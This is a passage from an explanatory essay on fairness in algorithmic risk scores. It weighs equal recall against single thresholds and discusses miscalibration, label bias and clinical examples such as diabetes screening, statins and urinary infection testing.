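Precision doesn't count the people the programme misses, so two groups can have equal precision but very different chances of being found. Loi and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from Long, in which a teacher grades 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students. In each group, two-thirds of the A grades and two-thirds of the B grades are correct. Yet among students who wrote A papers, only 2 of the 102 Buddhists receive an A, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims.

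Requiring equal precision can also lead an agency to pass over the people most likely to need help. Suppose group A has ten people at 90% risk and ten at 50%, while everyone in group B is at 50%. If the agency must help people in both groups at equal precision, it can select only the people at 50% from group A, because precision in group B cannot be higher than that. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz prove in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* that requiring equal precision can make it optimal to select the people with the lowest scores in one group. Equal recall avoids this, because the best way to achieve it is always to start with the highest scores in each group.

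False positives do little harm in an assistive programme, but when places are scarce, each one takes a place that a true case could have had. That is a reason to keep the total number of false positives low, but it gives little reason to spread them equally across groups.

This argument does not require recall to be exactly equal. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) proposes a rule that allows larger gaps in error rates when the groups differ more in risk. In its example, every defendant in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending and every defendant in another has a 49% chance. A 50% threshold gives the first group a false positive rate of 100% and the second a rate of zero, a difference far out of proportion to the difference in risk.

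Their rule multiplies the difference in risk by a number that depends on the harm from each kind of error and from inequality between groups. With a multiplier of five, a two-point difference in risk would justify a ten-point gap in false positive rates. They apply the same approach to recall. An agency using it could accept some inequality in recall and make fewer swaps than full equality would require, but it would first have to decide how much inequality matters compared with missed cases.

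## The case for one threshold: equal risk, equal treatment

When the 240-place programme equalized recall, 70 people in group A at 60% risk lost their places, while everyone in group B at the same risk kept theirs. People who favour a single threshold think this is unfair to the 70, even though it made recall equal.

The best-known statement of this objection is about pretrial detention. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues point out that a court with race-specific thresholds may release a Black defendant but detain a white defendant who is just as risky. For example, if a court detained white defendants who score above 4 on a ten-point scale and Black defendants who score above 6, it would jail a white defendant with a score of 5 and release a Black defendant with the same score. A single threshold holds everyone to the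 same standard, and it also prevents the most crime for a given number of people in jail.

### Why one threshold prevents the most crime

Corbett-Davies and colleagues value a detention policy by the crimes it prevents minus the cost of detaining people. Let *Y* = 1 for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released, and *D* = 1 for a defendant whom the court detains. The cost of detaining one person, measured in crimes prevented, is *c*. If preventing a crime is worth four times as much as it costs to detain someone, *c* is 0.25. The average value per defendant, which they call immediate utility, is:

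utility = average of (*Y* × *D*) − *c* × average of *D*

The court does not know *Y* when it decides. It knows only the defendant's risk, *p*, which is the probability that *Y* = 1 given the information on record. Putting *p* in place of *Y* gives:

utility = average of *D* × (*p* − *c*)

Each person the court detains therefore adds *p* − *c*. When *c* is 0.25, detaining someone at 40% risk adds 0.15 and detaining someone at 10% risk subtracts 0.15. The best policy is to detain everyone whose risk is above *c* and nobody whose risk is below it. Once the court knows a defendant's risk, race makes no difference to the calculation.

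The same rule is best when the number of places is fixed, because each value of *c* selects a particular number of people. This is why the 240-place programme discussed earlier could not reach more than 144 expected cases.

The proof assumes that every violent crime does the same harm and every detention imposes the same burden, though the result holds if these vary in known ways. It also counts only immediate effects and ignores how benefits and burdens fall on different groups, so it does not refute the planner's argument for separate thresholds. The theorem shows that equal error rates require giving up some benefit, but the claim that they are unfair depends on the separate idea that people at equal risk should be treated equally.

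### What equal false positive rates require

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that if the court must have the same false positive rate in every group, the best policy is still to use thresholds, but a different one for each group.

To see why, suppose the court detains someone at 20% risk and releases two people at 60% risk from the same group. Detaining the person at 20% adds 0.8 expected false positives, while detaining each person at 60% would add only 0.4. The court could therefore release the first person and detain the other two without changing the false positive rate. It would detain one more person but prevent 1.2 expected crimes instead of 0.2, for a net gain of 1 − *c*. The court can keep making such exchanges until everyone it detains in the group is at higher risk than everyone it releases, at which point it is using a threshold.

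The thresholds will almost always differ between groups, because a common threshold gives groups with different risk distributions the same false positive rate only by coincidence. The result also holds if the rates only have to be close. The paper proves the same for a rule that requires equal detention rates.

The theorem does not cover equal recall, but the best way to achieve it is also to start with the highest scores in each group.

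Both sides can use these results. Opponents of group-specific thresholds can argue that equalizing error rates sacrifices some public safety. By the paper's estimate, violent crime by released defendants in Broward County would rise 7% if false positive rates were equalized. Supporters can argue that if an agency has decided to equalize error rates, group-specific thresholds do so with the smallest loss of public safety.

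Corbett-Davies and colleagues say it is unclear which policy is best in a given case, but they see an advantage in a single threshold because American courts would probably apply their strictest review to race-specific ones. To reduce wrongful detention under a single threshold, they suggest that a court could collect better data, raise the threshold for everybody, or supervise risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

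### Why error rates differ under the same standard

Suppose a court detains everyone at 50% risk or more. In one group, the people it detains are all at 90% risk, and in another they are all at 55%. Precision is 90% in the first group and 55% in the second, although the court applies the same standard to both.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A court holds two groups to the same standard if the people at the margin, meaning the least risky people it detains in each group, are equally risky. Precision, recall and the false positive rate are averages that include many people far from the margin, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Researchers who study human decisions often have to rely on such averages because they cannot see the standard a police officer or judge uses. With a risk score, anyone who knows the thresholds can compare them directly.

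A group's error rate can also improve when its situation gets worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors begin to enforce minor drug laws, mainly against Black people. The new defendants are at low risk and go free before trial. If the court had been detaining 300 of 1,000 Black defendants who would not reoffend, adding 500 more such defendants and releasing them would lower the false positive rate from 30% to 20%. The court would still be detaining the same people, and 500 more people would have been arrested.

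A score can be equally accurate for two groups and still have a higher false positive rate for one of them. In the Broward County data, a single threshold that detained 30% of defendants would have detained 32% of the Black defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, against 14% of the white ones. But a similar model that Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted to data from the county ranked defendants about equally well within each group. A randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 76% of the time among Black defendants and 75% among white defendants.

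They then deliberately made the scores for Black defendants less accurate by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all their average score. The two false positive rates became equal only when the ranking for Black defendants was right 57% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. This weakens the claim by Hardt and colleagues that equal error rates encourage decision-makers to collect better data, because an agency could also equalize the rates by using worse data.

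Infra-marginality is a good reason not to infer a double standard from unequal error rates. It is a weaker answer to the case for equal recall, which is that people who need help are less likely to get it in one group than in another. That remains true even when the cause is a difference in the groups' risk distributions rather than a double standard.

### Long's argument from what people have reason to prefer

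Long gives the fullest argument that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. In Long's example, a teacher marks papers from two sections of a course by the same standard. Of the papers given a B, 80% deserved it and 20% deserved an A.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Papers given a B | 10 | 20 |
| Given a B but deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
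| Share of A papers given a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that students like him were four times as likely to get the wrong grade in his section as in the other. Long answers that the same paper would have got the same grade in section 1, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been there. The general argument has three premises:

1. A higher false positive rate in a group does not give its members a reason to prefer that they had belonged to another group.
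2. If a difference between groups gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair to their group.
3. If nobody can make that complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

Suppose instead that the teacher marks section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs, three of them wrongly. The error rate for A papers in section 1 rises to 15%. That is still well below the 40% in section 2, yet Filbert should now be glad to be in section 2.

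Long writes mainly about false positive rates but says that similar arguments apply to false negative rates, and so to recall. Under a single threshold in the 240-place programme, nobody at 40% risk gets a place, whether they are in group A or group B.

Equalising error rates can also lead to policies few people would want. The teacher would have to raise grades in section 2 or lower them in section 1, and there seems to be no reason to do either. Long also imagines a programme that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black people, so some Black people would get nothing while white people at the same risk got money. The Los Angeles programme is a similar real case, because equal recall would have given Black people fewer plans.

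Long uses an example to explain why equal error rates seem fair. Suppose a caving trip is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall, and the organizers know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough to go, but there are only 120 places. The fair method is a lottery that gives each of the 150 the same chance of being left out. Qualified men and women then have equal error rates, and anything else would be unfair. But a court does not know who will reoffend, so it can equalize the rates only by treating people differently when it has the same evidence about them.

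The grading example is convincing because a student's section has no effect on what the student writes. But race can affect where people live, how often the police stop them and whether they see a doctor, and therefore what is in their records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a view on which race partly consists of such social facts. If that view is right, it is unclear what it means to imagine the same person with the same record but a different race. Someone in group B whose need is poorly recorded may have good reason to wish to be in group A, where it would have been recorded. This is mainly an objection to the score, though a lower threshold may be the only remedy an agency has.

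Long could accept some race-specific thresholds. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and detention may well do more harm to Black defendants and their communities. A high false positive rate may add to the harm when many people from one neighbourhood are in jail unnecessarily. Either could justify a higher threshold for Black defendants. But such a threshold would be based on the size of the harm and would equalize error rates only by chance.

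### Hedden's coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) tests the statistical measures against a case that is clearly fair. Each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

| | Room A | Room B |
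|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm makes the best possible predictions without using people's room assignments. Of the eleven statistical measures of fairness that Hedden considers, it satisfies only calibration, even though the base rates are equal. If the algorithm is perfectly fair, none of the other ten measures can be necessary for fairness. Raising recall in room B to 90% would mean predicting heads for seven or eight people whose coins will probably land tails, just because of the room they are in.

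A single example can show that a measure is not necessary in every case, but it leaves open whether equal recall matters between races. The rooms in Hedden's example have no history of oppression and do not affect which coins people receive. Hedden accepts this and says the example need not be realistic, but Loi and colleagues' objection to arbitrary groups applies to it.

A coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, but a person's risk score comes from the records of other people who resemble them in whatever ways the model can detect. *People are not coins* (2022) is a reply to Hedden. According to a summary of it published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the coin argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use, and some of the rejected measures might even be necessary for fairness in those systems.

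The argument is also only about predictions, not how people use them. Hedden says that if a fair algorithm contributes to an unjust result, the best response may be to change something other than the algorithm, for example by using a different risk threshold for each group. The coin case is therefore a good reason to deny that unequal recall proves a score unfair, but it is not an argument against race-specific thresholds.

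### Levelling down

Equality can come from helping the worse-off group or from harming the better-off one. Philosophers call it levelling down when some people lose and nobody gains. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that many fair machine learning methods level down, because they achieve equality by making predictions worse for the groups they serve best, or even for everybody.

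An agency can satisfy equal recall by lowering one group's recall without raising the other's. In the 240-place programme, it could equalize recall at 12%, group B's level under a single threshold, by cutting group A's places from 200 to 60. This would leave 140 places empty and make nobody in group B better off.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalizing error rates can leave both groups worse off when predictions are used punitively. Suppose the best threshold for detention in Broward County is 25%. Equal false positive rates would then require thresholds of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper reverses these two figures, but only this order fits its argument.) White defendants between 17% and 25% risk would go to jail even though the benefit did not justify it. Black defendants between 25% and 31% risk would go free, and most of their victims would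 probably be Black, because violent crime usually happens between people who know each other. The Black defendants who went free would benefit, so the group as a whole loses only if the harm to victims outweighs that benefit, an assumption built into the 25% threshold.

Levelling down is much less of a problem when an assistive programme fills every place. In the 240-place programme and in Los Angeles, equal recall with all places filled reached fewer cases overall, but some people gained. An agency that adopts equal recall can avoid levelling down by requiring that every place be filled, but people who lose places to others at lower risk still have grounds to object.

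### The reply that other methods make the same trade

Rodolfa and colleagues answer the objection by considering what an agency would do without separate thresholds. It might test several models and choose a less accurate one that finds more equal shares of each group. Some people whom the most accurate model would have selected then go without help, even though the agency had the data to see that they were at high risk. Rodolfa and colleagues see this as the same trade-off as using separate thresholds, but less visible.

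In the 240-place programme, suppose the agency switches to a cruder score that is the same for people at 60% risk and people at 40%. It now has 790 people with the same score and gives out the places by lottery, without looking at anyone's group.

| | One threshold | Separate thresholds | Cruder score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, A and B | 40% and 12% | 26% and 26% | 24% and 19% |
| Expected cases reached | 144 | 130 | 111 |
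| People at 60% risk without a place | 0 | 70 | 167 |

Using the cruder score closes most of the gap in recall but reaches 19 fewer cases than using separate thresholds. It also denies places to more than twice as many people at 60% risk while giving places to people at 40% risk. An official who rejects separate thresholds because they pass over high-risk people has even more reason to reject the cruder score.

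The reply does not work against critics such as Corbett-Davies and Goel, who recommend the most accurate score available and, in most cases, a single threshold. They would reject both methods. If it is wrong to pass over people at higher risk in order to equalize recall, it is still wrong when another policy does the same. The reply establishes that separate thresholds are no worse than some popular alternatives, but the case that they are fair has to come from the arguments for equal recall.

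The two methods also differ in whether race can decide an individual's case, which many people care about. Under separate thresholds, a person in group A can lose a place that she would have kept with the same record in group B. Under the cruder score, her group makes no difference, because the lottery gives everyone the same chance. Someone who thinks the wrong is using race to decide an individual's case can therefore consistently accept the cruder score and reject separate thresholds. The reply succeeds only against people who think the wrong is helping someone at lower risk.

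Separate thresholds do make the tradeoff more transparent. The agency can count the people who lost places and state how much lower their replacements' risk was, whereas if it chooses a cruder model, nobody may ever work out who lost a place. This is a good reason to use separate thresholds if an agency has already decided that more equal recall is worth some loss of accuracy.

### What counts as a similar case

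Defenders of a single threshold often appeal to a principle that the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, that similar individuals should be treated similarly. This is called individual fairness. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, state it as a limit on how much results may differ:

difference in result ≤ *L* × difference between the people

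Here *L* is a fixed number, and a smaller *L* makes the rule stricter. If similarity is measured by risk, race-specific thresholds break the rule, because two people with the same risk can get different results.

Taken literally, though, the rule also counts against a single threshold, which treats people just above and just below it in opposite ways. Small and colleagues describe a lending rule that uses lotteries to equalize error rates. White applicants with a credit score of 25 have a 50% chance of a loan, while those with 24.5 have none, although the lower-scoring group is only 1.03 times as likely to default. They propose making the chance of a loan rise smoothly with the score. They also treat people of different races as too different to count as similar, so their version of the rule does not forbid race-specific thresholds.

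The principle therefore gives little guidance until someone decides what makes people similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both sides of the COMPAS dispute could appeal to it. People could count as similar because they have the same score or because they will have the same outcome, and the second view would favour equal error rates. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, list the conflict with individual fairness, which they call "latent affirmative action", among the main criticisms of group measures. But they add that individual fairness is not enough by itself, because a model that gave everyone the same result would satisfy it.

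Even if "similar" means equally risky, who counts as similar depends on what information the score uses. Two people at 60% risk under one model may be at 75% and 45% under a better one. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show how a malicious official could exploit this. Suppose 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants would reoffend, and the court detains anyone at 30% risk or more. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into groups at 10%, 20% and 40% risk, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. They have no evidence that anyone has done this deliberately, but say that carelessness could have a similar effect.

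The same problem can occur in an assistive programme that has poor records for group B. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Hu makes the related point that a score can be calibrated for Black and white people but not for other groupings, such as men and women, and that only a perfect score is calibrated for every possible group. Whether two people have "the same risk" therefore depends on the model and on which groups someone has checked.

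This reply shows that a single threshold does not guarantee equal treatment. It is a weaker argument for equal recall, because the obvious remedy for missing information is to collect it. Lowering the threshold for group B would select more of its members, but the agency still could not tell from the score which of them needed help. If better information is unavailable and the score is equally reliable for both groups, the agency has no evidence that one person at 60% risk needs a place more than another person at the same risk. It would then have to justify choosing between them by race on grounds other than need.

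## The conditional view: when the same score does not mean the same thing

The argument for one threshold assumes that people with the same score have the same risk, and that selection does each of them about the same amount of good or harm. Some researchers accept the argument only where those assumptions hold. On this conditional view, an agency should not use different thresholds just to equalize recall, but it may need them when the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, or when errors or benefits matter more for one group than another.

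Four problems can lead an agency to consider separate thresholds, but they call for different repairs.

| Problem | What happens | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | The same score means different risks in different groups | Recalibrate the score, or set thresholds that match the same risk |
| Label bias | The records miss more of one group's cases | Predict a different outcome |
| Weak predictors | The available data predict less well for one group | Collect better data |
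| Different stakes | Selection helps or harms one group more | Set thresholds by expected benefit |

### When the score is miscalibrated

Suppose a score corresponds to these actual risks in two groups.

| Score | Actual risk in group A | Actual risk in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 80% |

Suppose an agency wants to help everyone at 60% risk or more, and that 60% risk corresponds to a score of 0.7 in group A but 0.5 in group B. With a single threshold of 0.7, the agency accepts people in group A at 60% risk but turns away people in group B at the same risk. With thresholds of 0.7 for A and 0.5 for B, it accepts everyone at 60% risk or more in both groups, so the two score thresholds amount to one threshold on actual risk. Anyone who thinks people at equal risk should get equal treatment must therefore support either these thresholds or a correction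 to the score.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, give the general rule. Let *b* be the benefit of treating someone who will have the outcome, and *h* the harm of treating someone who will not. Treating a person is worthwhile on average if risk × *b* is greater than (1 − risk) × *h*, which rearranges to:

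risk > *h* / (*h* + *b*)

If *b* and *h* are the same for everyone, the risk threshold is too. The agency then has to find the score at which each group's actual risk reaches that threshold. This cutoff score is the same in every group if the score is calibrated, but it can differ between groups if the score is miscalibrated, even though the agency is applying the same risk threshold to everyone.

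Recalibration corrects the score itself. The agency replaces each score with the rate at which people in the same group with that score had the outcome in the past. In the example, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.4 in group A and 0.6 in group B. A single threshold of 0.6 on the new score selects the same people as the old thresholds of 0.7 for group A and 0.5 for group B. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) notes that many other transformations would also make scores mean the same thing in each group, but this one has the smallest average squared error.

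Recalibration is usually better than separate thresholds because it corrects the whole score, while a pair of thresholds corrects for the error at only one level of risk. If the programme gained or lost places, the agency would need a new pair. The uncorrected scores would also still mislead any caseworker who read them.

An agency that recalibrates by race uses race as a model input to estimate a person's risk. With race-specific thresholds, it uses race to decide how high that risk must be for the person to be selected. The two methods can select the same people when the score is miscalibrated. But if the score is already calibrated, an agency that sets separate thresholds knowingly requires people in one group to be at higher risk than people in another, as the 240-place programme did when it equalized recall. Someone can therefore consistently accept race as a model input and reject its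 use in setting thresholds.

### Diabetes screening at 1.5% risk

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) tested both uses of race on data from a national health survey of 18,000 American adults. Earlier medical research suggested that diabetes screening does more good than harm for people whose risk is above 1.5%. By the rule above, this threshold implies that finding one case is worth about 66 unnecessary tests.

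They first built a model that used age and body mass index but not race. Among people with an estimated risk of 1%, about 0.5% of white people and 1.6% of Asian people had diabetes. A 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 had an estimated risk of 1.15%, too low for screening, although the actual rate among such patients was close to 2%. For a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, the estimate was 1.9% and the actual rate 1.3%. With a single threshold on this score, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would have a test that was not worthwhile.

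A doctor who had only this score could correct for the error by screening Asian patients at a score just below 1% and white patients only above 1.9%. The American Diabetes Association's 2026 guidelines make a simpler adjustment of this kind by recommending that Asian people be screened at a lower body mass index than others, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (Floyd, Pillai and Artiga, 2026), a review for the health policy organisation KFF. The review adds that using race this way may lead to earlier diagnosis but also to unnecessary screening.

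Chohlas-Wood and colleagues then corrected the scores by adding race and ethnicity to the model. They used the corrected scores to see what would happen if doctors set a separate threshold for each group to equalize either the share of people screened or the share of cases missed.

| | White people | Asian people |
|---|---|---|
| Screened with one threshold of 1.5% | 76% | 93% |
| Cases missed with one threshold of 1.5% | 1.7% | Under 0.1% |
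| Thresholds for equal screening rates | About 1% | About 2.5% |
| Thresholds for equal recall | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Equal recall would mean screening white people at 1% risk, for whom the test does more harm than good, and not screening Asian people at 2% risk, who would benefit on balance. This would find a few more white people with diabetes, but both groups would be worse off on average.

A single threshold is easy to defend here because recall was already above 98% in both groups and there was no shortage of tests. In a programme with few places and low recall, equalizing recall would help some people with a much stronger claim.

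### Statins and equal error rates

American guidelines recommend that doctors consider statins, which lower cholesterol, for people with a 7.5% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and more intensive treatment at 20%. The standard equations for estimating this risk were miscalibrated for some groups defined by race and sex. Researchers refitted them using records of 25,619 people from six long-running studies. They compared an ordinary model with one recalibrated by group and one trained to have similar error rates in every group.

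| Model | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Actual risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Trained for equal error rates | 4.2% | 43.6% |

The model trained for equal error rates was badly miscalibrated. Many people who scored just under 20% had more than twice that risk, so a doctor following the guidelines would not have offered them the more intensive treatment.

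Recalibration worked less well within groups than these overall figures suggest. At a score of 7.5% it improved calibration for every group, but at 20% it made calibration worse for some. Among Black men who scored 20%, the actual risk was about 17% under the ordinary model and about 27% after recalibration. The recalibration sample had only 2,562 people, few of them at high risk, so these estimates are very uncertain. An agency with little data on a group may do better to leave a nearly calibrated score alone. Recalibration also widened the differences between groups in false negative rates at 7.5%, so it is not a reliable way to equalize recall.

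Pfohl and colleagues ran a larger set of tests on the same treatment decision. They trained some models to reduce differences between groups and others to do as well as possible for the worst-served group. They judged each model by its net benefit, which is the number of cases treated minus the number of unnecessary treatments, weighted by their harm. These models typically gave no group a greater net benefit than an ordinary model whose threshold reflected its calibration, patients' preferences and the evidence on treatment. The result depends on doctors being able to treat everyone above the threshold and on the records being equally accurate for every group.

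### When the records are wrong

Label bias violates the second assumption, and an ordinary calibration check cannot detect it, because a score can predict the recorded outcome equally well for every group while understating one group's need.

The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and health systems spent less on Black patients because those patients had less access to care.

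Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the programme in the study automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. At that percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Yet Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the score was well calibrated for cost, and recalibrating it against the same records would have changed almost nothing.

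A lower threshold for Black patients would have brought more of them into the programme. But it would have chosen those with the highest expected costs, who were not always the sickest. Someone who was seriously ill but rarely saw a doctor could still have scored too low. Changing what the model predicted was a better solution. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer to replace cost alone with a target that also included the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than 80% on one measure. The researchers calculated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

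### Why biased records also distort recall

An agency that wants equal recall has to count each group's cases, but it can count only those in its records. Suppose two groups each have 100 people with an illness, and doctors have diagnosed 90 in group A and 50 in group B. A model trained on diagnoses selects 60% of the diagnosed people in each group but only 20% of the ill people who are undiagnosed, because people who rarely see a doctor have little in their records to raise their scores.

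| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the illness | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed | 90 | 50 |
| Diagnosed and selected | 54 | 30 |
| Undiagnosed and selected | 2 | 10 |
| Recall according to the records | 60% | 60% |
| Actual recall | 56% | 40% |

The agency would conclude that it had already achieved equal recall, although a sick person in group B was much less likely to be found. An algorithm that set thresholds from these records would leave the gap in place.

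Missing cases distort recall when the same circumstance, such as seldom seeing a doctor, keeps people out of the records and also lowers their scores. If doctors had missed people in group B at random, the diagnosed half would be representative of all the cases, and recall would be about right. Recorded base rates are too low even when cases are missing at random, so proportional recall, the rule that the Los Angeles team considered, would give less help to a group whose need often goes unrecorded.

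Chohlas-Wood and colleagues could measure the effect because everyone in their survey had taken a blood test. They trained another model to predict only whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes. It underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. The model had race and ethnicity as inputs, so using race to predict a biased outcome does not remove the bias.

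Criminal offending cannot be measured directly, as some diseases can with a blood test. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that adding information to a model can then make its predictions worse. Of two people with the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on offending, that person is also less likely to offend again, but may still be more likely to be arrested. In that case, a model that uses the neighbourhood to predict arrests will raise the score of the person who is less likely to offend.

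Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving out an input can improve predictions of the true outcome if, after accounting for the other inputs, that input raises the chance of the recorded outcome but lowers the chance of the true one, or the reverse. This qualifies the usual advice to collect more data when error rates are unequal. To apply the rule, an agency has to make assumptions about behaviour it cannot observe. When the researchers tested the idea on records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies, they had to simulate who later offended.

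An agency that has no better outcome measure can partly compensate for label bias with group-specific thresholds if it knows how large the bias is. For example, if the records capture every case in group A but only half the cases in group B at each level of risk, a recorded risk of 20% in B means an actual risk of 40%. The agency could then set thresholds as it would for any miscalibrated score. Without outside evidence of the bias, such as a survey with blood tests, the agency would be guessing how much to adjust.

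### When the data predict less well for one group

Even a calibrated score can predict poorly for one group. A high threshold then misses many of the group's cases, like the borrowers with middling scores in Hardt and colleagues' argument. Recalibration does not help because the scores are already right on average. A lower threshold would select more of the group without showing which members are cases. Better information, such as a further medical test, would address the problem directly.

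Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied whether using race in the model could help. They used records of 4,230 patients in southern California who had surgery for bowel cancer, and a threshold of 5% risk of recurrence. In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that a patient whose cancer returned had a higher score than one whose cancer did not.

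| | Race left out | Race as an input | Separate model for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed, white patients | 3.1% | 7.9% | 8.4% |
| Recurrences missed, Hispanic patients | 12.0% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Ranking accuracy, white patients | 76% | 76% | 75% |
| Ranking accuracy, Hispanic patients | 72% | 71% | 68% |

Separate models made recall almost equal, but they ranked Hispanic patients less accurately and missed more recurrences among white patients. One likely reason is that each model was trained on far fewer patients. Making race an input improved calibration for Black patients without much loss of accuracy. Compared with the model without race, the model with race had a higher net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients and a lower net benefit for white and Black patients.

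For Hispanic patients, close follow-up for everyone would have had a slightly higher net benefit than any of the models, because even the low scorers were above the intended threshold on average. About 6% of Hispanic patients who scored below 5% had a recurrence, compared with only about 1% of white patients with such scores. Weak prediction and miscalibration occurred together in this case, and a lower threshold for Hispanic patients would have been a reasonable temporary repair. However, the differences in net benefit were small and would need to be confirmed in other patients.

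### When benefits or harms differ

Different thresholds can be justified even when a score is perfectly calibrated, if selection affects the groups differently. Suppose treatment is worthwhile above a risk of *h* / (*h* + *b*), where *b* is the benefit to a case and *h* is the harm to anyone else. If the benefit is four times the harm, the threshold is 20%. If it is only twice the harm, the threshold rises to 33%. Long makes this kind of argument in suggesting that detention may do more harm to Black defendants.

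When places are limited, the agency should compare how much good each place would do. Suppose the 240-place programme prevented 30% of the cases it reached in group A and 45% in group B. Helping someone in A at 60% risk would then prevent 0.18 cases on average, as would helping someone in B at 40% risk. The thresholds that equalized recall would therefore also prevent the most cases. This 1.5-fold difference in effectiveness resembles the planner's weight of 1.5 on group B, but it is a fact about the programme that a trial could test rather than a preference.

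Race is usually a poor measure of such differences. In Boston, Black residents tend to live farther from the main courthouse than white residents, so free rides to court cost more to provide for them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents due in court, a budget of $10,000 and a cost of $5 a mile. The most efficient plan produced 730 additional court appearances and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides reduced the additional appearances to 710.

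An agency could account for the cost using each person's distance, without considering race. Whether to give up 20 appearances for an even split is a separate question about values. When the researchers gave 144 Americans a similar choice, only 19% preferred the most efficient plan, and the most common choice was a split that matched the population.

In gout treatment, race can have a more limited role. Allopurinol, a common gout drug, causes dangerous skin reactions more often in Asian and African American patients. According to Floyd and colleagues, rheumatologists' guidelines have separate screening recommendations for these patients, and screening for the gene variant associated with the reactions has made these reactions much less common. Race affects who gets tested, but the much more informative test result can then guide the choice of drug.

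### More equal recall without a clear gain for patients

In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) asked whether more equal recall improves outcomes after accounting for benefits and harms. They studied UTICalc, which estimates the chance that a feverish young child has a urinary tract infection. The calculator recommends testing when the risk is 2% or more. Testing requires a urine sample, usually taken through an uncomfortable catheter.

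The first version used race as an input. A version released in 2022 replaced race with the child's history of infections and the length of the fever. The threshold stayed at 2% for everyone. On a small test set, the gap in recall between Black and other children fell from about 44 percentage points to 14.

The changes altered whether 77 of the 292 children met the standard for a catheter. Of the 112 Black children, 27 newly met it and 7 no longer did. Of the 180 other children, 8 newly met it and 35 no longer did. Yet the average value of the decisions barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference in value between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, which could easily be due to chance.

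Anderson and colleagues conclude that a model can make fairer predictions without producing fairer results. This is hard to judge because they based their measure of value on medical bills. They counted a missed infection as another emergency visit and a course of antibiotics, and left out pain and lasting kidney damage. If they had included those harms, finding more infections in Black children might have looked more valuable. The new inputs may also explain part of the change in recall, so the study does not isolate the effect of removing race.

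### Kidney and lung formulas

American medicine has long adjusted some measurements by race, and several of these adjustments made it harder for Black patients to get care. One was in the formula that estimates how well kidneys filter blood. Before 2021, laboratories typically reported one estimate for Black patients and another for everyone else, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). The estimate for Black patients was higher, which made their kidneys look healthier.

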